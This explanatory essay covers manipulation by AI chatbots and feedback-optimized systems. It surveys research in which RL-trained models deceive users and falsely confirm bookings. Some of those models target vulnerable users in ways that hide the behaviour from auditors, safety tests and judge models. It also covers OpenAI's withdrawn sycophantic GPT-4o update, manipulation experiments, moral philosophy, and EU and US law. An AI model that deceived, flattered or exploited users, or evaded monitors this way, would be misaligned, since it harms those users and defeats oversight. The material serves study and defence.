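Targeting a small share of users also makes the behavior hard to find. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to only 2% of its users, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful replies (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests were even less effective. When the researchers ran their trained models through published tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), the scores often hardly changed, and for the model that targeted 2% of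 users, they were no different from those of the original model.

### Safety training and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the published tests. A designer who relied on those scores could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

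The other remedy was a judge, a second language model that read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a five-point scale on which they rejected anything above two. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The judges often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the judges stopped the model from learning to claim false successes, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. That tactic is harder to catch, because a traveler who is told a false booking succeeded will eventually discover the lie, while one who is talked out of going because of the weather may never suspect that the advice hid an error.

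Judges failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and action-advice settings, they didn't recognize much of the harmful behavior. In therapy talk and politics, they recognized most of it, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations the judges let through.

The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. What a language model writes as its reasoning may not be what produces its answer, so this apparent evidence of intent is uncertain, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from it.

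### What the simulation leaves open

All these results depend on simulated users. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they admit that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. They didn't run the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and might have meant encouraging someone's addiction. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but it doesn't show how many real users do. Their best reply is the 2% result, which means the danger doesn't depend on most users rewarding manipulation. They also cite work by Jiaxin Wen and others, who found that models trained on the ratings of paid reviewers became better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

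*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of different sizes. Half of the simulated users in each setting were vulnerable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others. The rank correlation between this gap and model size, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.84 for therapy talk, +0.81 for action advice and +0.72 for political questions. Larger models therefore tended to show a smaller gap in therapy talk and a larger one in the other two settings.

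Further tests traced this reversal to details of the settings. In therapy talk, the model played a therapist and was given a profile that openly described the user as easily influenced. In the other two settings, it was a general assistant and had to infer from the user's writing style what he wanted to hear. A larger model may be better at this inference, and may also have safety training that affects its behavior more when it plays a therapist. An assessor therefore can't assume that a newer, larger model will be safer or more dangerous than the one it replaces. Most of the safety tests that Eshuijs and colleagues examined didn't predict which models would go wrong. The exception was a sycophancy test, whose scores were good predictors in the action-advice setting.

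The training method matters too. Williams and colleagues picked the most extreme conversations from a large pool, so one unusual harmful reply could strongly influence the next version of the model. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so the model could learn a harmful tactic only if it already used it fairly often. They think this gave their models some protection. Their models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and several were old by 2026.

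Evidence from real ratings is scarcer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose users could leave a "Love Reaction" on a message. The researchers trained two versions to attract these reactions, one moderately and one aggressively, and compared them with the original in an A/B test with at least a million user messages per version. Both attracted more reactions than the original, and the aggressive version attracted the most. But the aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people like a warm goodbye. This fault is trivial compared with encouraging someone to gamble, but it came from real people's ratings.

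### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A much larger case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

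The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

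Before the update, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test that measures how much users like a model can't show whether they like it for a bad reason.

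OpenAI's account of its own mistake doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes or estimate how many people acted on bad advice. It does confirm that user ratings can contribute to flattery in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also suggests a limit to what public complaints can achieve. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days, but if the model had flattered only a small group of vulnerable users, far fewer people would have had reason to complain.

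### Measuring tendency and success separately

To find out whether a chatbot manipulates people, researchers measure its *tendency*, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its *success*, which is how much people change as a result. A guilt trip that everybody ignores counts toward tendency but not success, while a good argument that changes many minds counts toward success even though it isn't manipulative.

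Tendency is easier to measure because it doesn't require real people. *CogManip* (2026), for instance, tests models in long conversations with a simulated user, which avoids subjecting a real person to emotional coercion. But a model's score may be a poor predictor of how it will behave elsewhere. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares leading models on several kinds of task and finds that the ranking of models in one task doesn't carry over to another. It also finds that the highest rates of manipulation occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted it.

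*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both a model's tendency to manipulate people and its success in doing so. The researchers, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards that favored one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people. For the other half, they didn't mention tactics and instructed it not to deceive anyone.

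Participants then rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. Those in the policy group could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaign. The campaign, investments and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterward.

Another language model measured tendency by checking every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. In these conversations, both groups of participants changed their views more than the people who read cards, but there was no significant difference between the two groups. If the tactics were what changed people's minds, the group whose model was told to manipulate should have changed much more. The instructions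 to manipulate did make a difference in a few other comparisons, such as how many people reversed their view of a supplement.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. People were less likely to move toward the model's side after such appeals, and more likely to do so after it disparaged an opposing group. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. On supplements, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read cards.

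Neither measure captures manipulation exactly. The checker counted appeals to fear, but fear can be justified, like the fear raised by the pictures on cigarette packets. The measure of success counted everyone who changed, including people persuaded by a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy. A more informative result would combine the two, such as the number of people who changed their minds because of a claim the model had no grounds to make.

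### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests for advice. In their PUPPET experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the model. Two had a harmful hidden goal, such as promoting risky investments, two had a hidden goal meant to benefit the user, and two had no hidden goal. In each pair, one version received the person's profile, with details such as personality and values.

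Before and after the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Their ratings changed by an average of nearly 16 points out of 100, counting movement in both directions and including people whose chatbot had no hidden goal. The typical net change was close to zero. Giving the chatbot a harmful goal roughly doubled the odds of moving toward the harmful belief, which is better evidence of manipulation than the average change. If 25% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to 40%.

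Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Almost none of the scores were related to how much people's beliefs changed. The strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.14. So a designer can't show that a chatbot is harmless by showing that a detector finds few tactics in its messages.

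Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new rating from the conversation. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and adding personal details made little difference. The predictions were typically off by about 14 to 17 points, but a company could still use such a rough response model to choose the most effective of several replies, or to reject replies likely to mislead people.

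*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether such influence depends on staying hidden. In the experiment, 488 people took advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, the screen labeled each manipulative tactic and explained the goal behind it. This group's beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than the other participants' did. The result fits the view that much of this influence depends on people not recognizing it, but warning people that a chatbot could be manipulative might also make them resist good advice.

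The labels were accurate only because the system could read the chatbot's plan for each reply. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies from their text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Anyone who measures tendency by counting tactics faces the same difficulty.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen or offered. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the researchers randomly chose some of them, and for the next eight weeks the chatbot covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever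 a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point difference could easily be due to chance, although a broader measure of opinion did show a small effect.

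Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up a basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of participants had heard about it from the chatbot, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested topics about money. Even then, 40% never heard about it from the chatbot. The chatbot's arguments also had less effect on the people who did hear them. A few sentences in a conversation about something else had an estimated effect only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation about a basic income.

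Participants who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people both secretly and effectively just by changing a chatbot's instructions. They add that their chatbot was deliberately restrained, that they tested only one issue, and that further training might make a model more persuasive.

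If manipulation is hidden influence, the covert chatbot was the more manipulative of the two, although it changed people's opinions far less. Whether a designer manipulated people then depends on whether they tried to influence them in secret, regardless of how much opinions changed. The covert chatbot's smaller effect is also less reassuring about chatbots trained on ratings than about political propaganda, because a propagandist has to wait for the right subject to come up, while someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit smoking has already raised it.

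### The false booking confirmation

The booking model's objective rewards changing what the user believes. A causal diagram would have an arrow from the message to the user's belief that she has a ticket, and another from that belief to her thumbs up. If users could see the error, lying about it would no longer earn a good rating.

The lie also fails every test of how influence works except the pressure account's, since it puts no pressure on the user. She can't easily discover it, it gives her a false belief, and it keeps her from acting on her reason to book another flight. Training kept the false confirmation because it leads the user to press thumbs up, which makes it different from the grumpy man's lie about the street. The user can't refuse a bargain she doesn't know about, and the rating rises while the service it is supposed to measure gets worse.

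Both sides can agree on what is wrong with the message, and the remaining disagreement is about intention, as it was with the guilt screen. If manipulation requires intention, the model deceived the user but nobody manipulated her. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the confirmation is manipulative, and the training records are direct evidence that the model produces it because of its effect on users.

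Advice against the trip is harder to judge from one conversation, because bad weather can be a good reason not to travel. An assessor can rerun the conversation with a working booking tool. If the model mentions the weather only when the tool fails, the weather isn't why it advises against the trip, and the advice is manipulative for much the same reasons as the lie.

### Flattery

Whether flattery counts as manipulation depends on the kind, because the word covers everything from a friendly tone to reckless encouragement. A chatbot that opens with "Good question" gives most users no false belief that matters. They can see what it is doing, and many enjoy it without relying on it. If this counted as manipulation, ordinary politeness would too.

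Praise is different when someone relies on it to make a decision. Suppose a user asks whether her business plan is good enough to justify leaving her job. An assessor can resubmit the plan with an obvious flaw, such as costs that exceed its income. If the chatbot is just as enthusiastic, its praise doesn't depend on the plan's quality, and a user who takes it as an honest opinion makes a mistake that the chatbot caused. That is manipulative on the accounts based on mistakes and faulty beliefs, with the same reservation about intention. The influence is also hidden in the relevant sense, because she can't see that a bad plan would have received the same praise.

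The therapy model that singled out vulnerable users is the clearest case of manipulation. An assessor can test it by keeping the problem the same and changing only the user's profile. A chatbot may properly give different advice to a person with a heart condition, because the condition affects what is good for him, but being easily led doesn't make smoking any safer. If the model encourages a gullible user to keep smoking and advises an independent one to stop, the user's own reasons can't explain the difference, and the model is exploiting a weakness.

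OpenAI's update included both harmless and serious flattery. Its compliments alone would be a borderline case at most. Validating users' doubts and urging them to act on impulse comes much closer to manipulation, especially when they had asked for advice and took the answer as a considered judgment. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone at the company wanted this effect, so it didn't manipulate its users on definitions that require intention. Baron's view also counts recklessness, so the verdict there depends largely on how seriously the company should have taken its testers' doubts when the ratings looked so good.

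## Deciding whether the manipulation is wrong or unlawful

A chatbot or a loan offer can manipulate people without anyone having done wrong or broken the law. Manipulation sometimes saves lives, as when an interrogator manipulates a suspect into revealing where a bomb is hidden, and it sometimes leaves the person manipulated better off. Lawmakers also use their own definitions, which leave out some manipulation and cover some practices that manipulate nobody.

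### A clinic that makes its patients feel guilty

Suppose a clinic texts its patients the day before their appointments. A program tries different messages and keeps the ones that bring the most people in. When patients get a plain reminder of the time and place, 80% attend. When the message reads "Your nurse is counting on you. Please don't let her down," 88% attend. Most patients have never met the nurse, and the clinic gives canceled appointments to other patients, so canceling doesn't let her down. The manager reads the message, sees why it works and keeps it.

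This is manipulation on most accounts, because the message works through guilt that doesn't fit the facts. Klenk gives a harsher example: a digital health assistant looks through a user's purchases and tells him to be ashamed of a meal he ordered. The clinic is harder to judge because its message is mild and most of the people it brings in benefit from coming. If the message puts nobody off, 80 more patients in every thousand get the care they booked. But all thousand receive it, including 120 who still don't come. Some of those 120 are at home with a sick child and now also believe they have let down a nurse.

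### Whether manipulation is always wrong

The philosopher Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, which would make it wrong by definition, as murder is. He thinks a moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give us good reasons to condemn it. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, the clinic's staff would have to agree that the message was wrong before they could call it manipulation, so the label would give nobody a reason to stop sending it.

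If wrongness isn't part of the definition, there are three main positions:

- Manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences.
- Manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Philosophers call this *pro tanto* wrongness.
- We should presume that manipulation is wrong, but some circumstances defeat the presumption, and then nothing is wrong with it at all. Philosophers call this *prima facie* wrongness.

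If manipulation were always wrong, the clinic would have to drop its message even if patients would die from missing appointments. Few philosophers hold this view, which is as hard to accept as Kant's view that one may never lie. If the wrong can be outweighed, the benefit to 80 patients might justify the message, but the clinic would still have a reason to prefer an honest message that worked as well. It would have no such reason if the circumstances defeated the presumption that manipulation is wrong, as they do when a film plays on its audience's emotions or a soccer player feints to one side.

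Marcia Baron combines the last two positions, holding that manipulation isn't wrong at all in some settings and is wrong elsewhere unless something outweighs it. An assessor can therefore start with the setting. Patients expect a clinic to inform them, not to outwit them as an opponent would, so the presumption against the message stands. The assessor should then ask what the manipulation achieves that an honest method would not. If a message with a link for changing the appointment brought in 87% of patients, the guilt would add only ten visits per thousand, which is a much weaker justification than 80.

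Cohen rejects the presumption that manipulation is wrong, because his concept of manipulation includes so much harmless tact. But even he needs to explain why some manipulation is wrong.

### Harm

The most obvious explanation is that manipulation harms people. Manipulators trap partners in abusive relationships and talk customers into exploitative contracts. The clinic's message harms some patients too, such as one who loses a day's pay to attend a checkup that could have waited. But these harms are probably small compared with the benefits, and someone who dislikes the message may well dislike it even when it helps the patient.

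Few philosophers think that harm fully explains why manipulation is wrong. If it did, manipulating a person for her own good could never wrong her, and the debate about nudges would end once someone showed that nudges help people. More plausibly, manipulation is worse when it causes harm.

### Loss of autonomy

Another common explanation is that manipulation undermines *autonomy*, a person's control over her own decisions. This is why many medical ethicists think manipulation can invalidate consent. A patient who has decided to skip an appointment, but then goes because of groundless guilt, seems to have lost some of that control.

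But the patient had also made the appointment. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into staying away, he seems to support her autonomy. Defenders of the autonomy explanation could reply that he does nothing wrong. Or they could say that he temporarily reduces her autonomy while increasing it overall, which would explain why helping her honestly would have been better. The second reply also explains how a patient can be glad she went to the clinic and still object to how it got her there.

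Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate or deceive people has little to do with autonomy. One reason she gives is that manipulation doesn't take away a person's ability to choose, and usually depends on their making a choice. The other is that an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation, since it is a common and often valuable part of human life. Her best-known example is romantic love, which people often encourage in each other by methods we could fairly call manipulative.

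Both points have replies. Autonomy can mean more than making a choice, and false beliefs and pressure can reduce it by keeping people from their own goals. A traveler given wrong directions, for example, still chooses every turn but doesn't reach her destination. As for romance, a defender can say that manipulation an autonomous person would accept isn't wrong, so it isn't a counterexample.

The reply about goals is convincing for the lender's false deadline, which hurries borrowers into loans they may not want. It is less convincing for the clinic, because most patients want to be healthy and the message helps them. The clinic's case depends more on whether patients would accept such messages if they understood them. The clinic could ask them, and those who said no would have the stronger complaint.

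### Treating people as levers

Claudia Mills argues that manipulation is wrong because of the manipulator's attitude toward reasons. A manipulator, she writes, is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one. The clinic's program fits this description. It kept the sentence about the nurse because attendance rose, and it would have kept a true sentence about the patient's health, or a lie, for the same reason.

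The idea goes back to Kant's principle that we should treat people as rational beings and never merely as tools. The principle is more plausible if it allows appeals to emotions that fit the facts, because allowing only unemotional argument would prevent the clinic from sending even a friendly message. Suppose that patients who failed to cancel last week kept 40 others waiting for treatment. Telling patients this might make them feel guilty about not canceling, but it would also give them a good reason to cancel in time.

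The clinic could object that it isn't using its patients as tools, because it is serving their interests. Renzo answers that someone who manipulates you for your own good still imposes an end on you, namely that you achieve your goal, when you should be free to decide whether to pursue it. This answer is strong for patients who had decided not to come, because competent adults are free to skip a checkup, even unwisely.

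Two other explanations count against the clinic. Patricia Greenspan holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. A patient's sister might tease her into going with a little undeserved guilt without violating those terms, but patients rely on a clinic to be straightforward about their care. Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes, such as a patient's belief that she is letting down a nurse. Critics doubt that this explains why people feel violated when they discover the manipulation. A patient who learned that a program had picked the sentence to influence her would probably be angry with the clinic, not just annoyed at having been wrong.

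### The breach of some other right

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation.

Someone who agrees with Gibert would ask which right the clinic infringed. Patients may have a right not to be misled by the people who treat them, and the sentence about the nurse is misleading. If the program also searched medical records for signs of anxiety to decide who gets the message, that search might infringe a right to confidentiality. But if the clinic infringed no right, Gibert would not consider the message wrong, however much it relied on guilt.

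This approach is useful in practice because it makes the assessor identify a specific complaint. Its defenders still have to show that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation violates a right we have independent reasons to believe in. A right not to be made to feel guilty without cause would cover the clinic, but it looks invented to give the desired answer.

So most of these explanations give patients some ground for complaint, even though the message does more good than harm. The complaint is modest, and the benefit could outweigh it, but only if the clinic had tried honest messages and found that they worked much less well.

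### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, and three of its bans are relevant to people who design scores or train systems on human reactions. These bans have applied since February 2, 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the bans. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively.

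The ban on manipulation has four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to decide differently.
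4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

A system must meet all four conditions, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behavior and the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether the harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people suffer it, how vulnerable they are, and whether it builds up or lasts.

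The last condition probably puts the clinic's message outside the ban. The European Commission concludes that the ban doesn't apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, since a smoker's temporary discomfort isn't significant harm. But the ban would apply to a well-being chatbot that exploited users' weaknesses and got them to exercise without rest or water, if heart attacks were a likely result. This would be true even if its provider only wanted to make people healthier.

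The lender's late-night message closely resembles another of the Commission's examples, in which an advertiser secretly uses software to read people's emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but it is unlawful under Article 5 only if the harm is significant. The harm from the lender's message would hardly be significant if it led to a few small loans that borrowers soon repaid, though it might be if it led to thousands of loans that tired people couldn't repay.

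In the Commission's reading, a system can use "purposefully manipulative" techniques even if no human intended it to, though the phrase suggests otherwise. The system may have learned them from its training data or because people rated them highly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also treats the ban as applying without any intention to manipulate. If a chatbot learned to encourage gullible users' addictions, the company behind it therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that no employee had thought of the tactic. It could still argue that the behavior was incidental and that it had taken appropriate precautions.

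Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect the average member of the group it targets. That test would work poorly for a chatbot that treats 98% of its users well and manipulates the rest. The Commission lets authorities consider the effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is personalized, so the ban could apply to such a chatbot.

### Exploited vulnerabilities and social scoring

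Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the ban on manipulation, this ban applies only if the system materially distorts behavior and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But it doesn't require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because it rests on the assumption that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

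Heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness can't, since it can happen to anyone. A lender that used AI to find people in poor neighborhoods and advertise ruinous loans to them would closely resemble one of the Commission's examples. Gullibility isn't a listed vulnerability, so a case about the chatbot that targeted gullible users would normally have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

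The ban on *social scoring* requires neither manipulation nor significant harm. It applies to AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. One of the Commission's examples is a city that withdraws benefits from residents who return library books late or do too little volunteering. The ban could apply even if the residents fully understood the rules and responded sensibly to them.

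Ordinary credit scoring is lawful if it uses relevant financial information, such as income and debts, and follows consumer law. An insurer may charge a monitored driver more for speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk. The lender that gives ten points to applicants who let it read their private messages would face greater legal risk. The messages come from an unrelated part of life, and the Commission notes that rewarding some people means treating others less favorably. The lender couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that applicants can refuse. If an authority investigated, it would have to show that its data were relevant and that the treatment was justified.

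The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended Article 5 to also ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban on non-consensual sexual images has applied since December 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). The amendment doesn't change the wording of the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and social scoring. It also postpones the detailed duties for many high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. So in late 2026 a European lender already has to avoid the banned practices, but doesn't yet have to meet the Act's special requirements for credit scores.

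The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also applies. It protects consumers from misleading and aggressive sales methods, with or without AI, and unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm. It prohibits most such practices if they are likely to lead an average consumer to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. An annex specifically bans falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. The lender's countdown clock is therefore illegal in Europe even if every borrower can easily afford the loan.

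### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no general federal law against manipulation. The main law that a regulator could use is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if the misleading part matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

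- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive or harm anyone. The false deadline is a straightforward case of deception. A 2022 FTC staff report lists baseless countdown timers among *dark patterns*, designs that trick people or push them into choices.

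The late-night message is harder to challenge, because everything in it is true. The FTC would probably have to call it unfair. In 1980 it explained that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, which would help its case. But the lender would say that borrowers could have avoided the injury by waiting until morning. The FTC would then need evidence that they couldn't reasonably be expected to wait, such as data showing that people who borrowed at night regretted it far more often than those who borrowed by day.

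The clinic faces much less legal risk. Under the same 1980 statement, emotional effects alone don't ordinarily make a practice unfair, and here the patients also get a health benefit. Many American clinics are also nonprofits, which are largely outside the FTC's authority.

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had signed up customers for its subscription service, Prime, without their consent and deliberately made it difficult to cancel. Employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and stop using one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That button, like the one on the lender's guilt screen, made people say something awkward in order to refuse.

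The case shows that American regulators can act against pressure and obstruction as well as lies, but it isn't a ruling that manipulation as such is illegal. The FTC relied partly on Section 5 and partly on a separate law about online subscriptions, which requires sellers to disclose their terms, get informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. That law also made the penalty possible, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. A lender that manipulates people without selling them a subscription may therefore face less risk of a fine.

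### Sunstein's proposed right

Cass Sunstein proposed a legal right against manipulation in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to artificial intelligence, faked videos, social pressure, nudges and needless obstacles. People cannot currently rely on this right in an American court.

Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture what people ordinarily mean by manipulation, but he doesn't think the law needs one. The right not to be manipulated would cover only certain forms of manipulation, so an approximate definition would be enough if it identified the forms that governments ought to regulate. This is a sensible way around the philosophers' disagreement, because a legislature could, for example, ban false deadlines without deciding whether streak counters are manipulative.

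However, the easy cases are often illegal already, as the false deadline is. A new right would make the most difference in cases like the late-night message, which use true information to appeal to people at their weakest. In those cases, a company would struggle to tell from an approximate definition what it is allowed to do. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by listing specific practices, as the European directive does, but designers who let software search for new tactics would soon find some that aren't on the list.

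Such a right also wouldn't answer Gibert. If a legislature created it because manipulation is wrong, the right couldn't explain why manipulation was wrong before the right existed.

### Where law and ethics give different answers

The biggest difference concerns harm. Someone who manipulates a person for her own good may wrong her, yet the AI Act doesn't prohibit most such cases, and an American regulator would have to count the benefits in the manipulator's favor. There are good reasons for this restraint. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are large, and a government that punished every undeserved guilt trip would have to police much of ordinary life. But a designer can't conclude that nobody has a complaint just because a practice is legal. If the clinic's lawyer tells the manager that the message is legal, she still doesn't know whether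 her patients would mind it.

The law depends less on intention than many philosophers' accounts of manipulation do. European and American regulators could act against the lender's guilt screen, if it had the necessary effects, even if nobody at the company knew why it worked. The European Commission asks whether a company could have foreseen the harm and took precautions, which is close to asking whether it was morally reckless. This approach is practical because regulators can examine test results and release records more easily than they can discover what a manager was thinking. A company may therefore break the law without manipulating anybody, as some philosophers define manipulation.

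The European Commission also treats compliance with other laws as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. That is reasonable evidence for a regulator, because many of those laws require companies to be open with people. But compliance does less to show that a practice is morally acceptable, because an incentive can be open and lawful and still treat people badly.

The insurer that raised its ordinary price before offering monitored drivers a discount could be such a case. If its figures are accurate and its customers understand the terms, it deceives nobody. Insurers are allowed to reward safe driving, and an authority has little reason to intervene under Article 5 unless the insurer targets poor or otherwise vulnerable people. It may have broken a local rule on insurance prices, depending on where it operated. Yet it raised the price just to make refusing monitoring expensive, and this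 left both Alice and Beth worse off.

The law may also permit the pass mark that left qualified people barely better off for being approved. The ban on social scoring wouldn't apply if the score used only relevant financial information and complied with credit law. Neither Article 5 nor Section 5 requires a designer to keep a rule's social burden low.

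## Changing a design that manipulates

Some manipulative features are easy to remove. The lender can delete the countdown clock from its app in an afternoon. Deleting the guilt screen achieves less, because the program that produced it may produce another. To prevent that, the lender has to change what the program optimizes. The change can be small, such as blocking one way of scoring well, or as large as letting borrowers decide how the app may influence them.

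### Blocking the path through the person

A *path-specific objective* excludes the effects an action has through people's state of mind. The program scores each action as if their state of mind were what it would have been under some default action, so changing people's state of mind doesn't raise the score.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A program with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so pushing doesn't raise the score and the program goes the long way. It still responds to where the person is, and takes the short way if they fall in by accident,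 but it has no incentive to move them.

The lender could treat guilt like the person's position. Its response model predicted 6 acceptances per 100 users for the guilt screen and 4 for the plain one. With a path-specific objective, the program recalculates the guilt screen's figure with users' guilt fixed at the level the plain screen would cause. If guilt was the only reason for the difference, the figure drops to 4 and the guilt screen loses its advantage, while a screen that does better because it shows the interest rate more clearly keeps its advantage. Nobody has to decide how much guilt borrowers should feel. But the lender loses two acceptances per 100 users and needs a response model that represents guilt separately. For effects that unfold over several steps, experiments alone generally can't provide the necessary figures, so the designer also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

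A cruder version stops the gradient by leaving out the part that runs through people's responses. The college would then give up the lower error it could get by steering its students.

Both versions fail if another part of the process restores the incentive. If a college stops the gradient but still chooses between forecasts by A/B testing, its forecasts will drift back toward the extremes, so it has to apply the same correction whenever it compares them.

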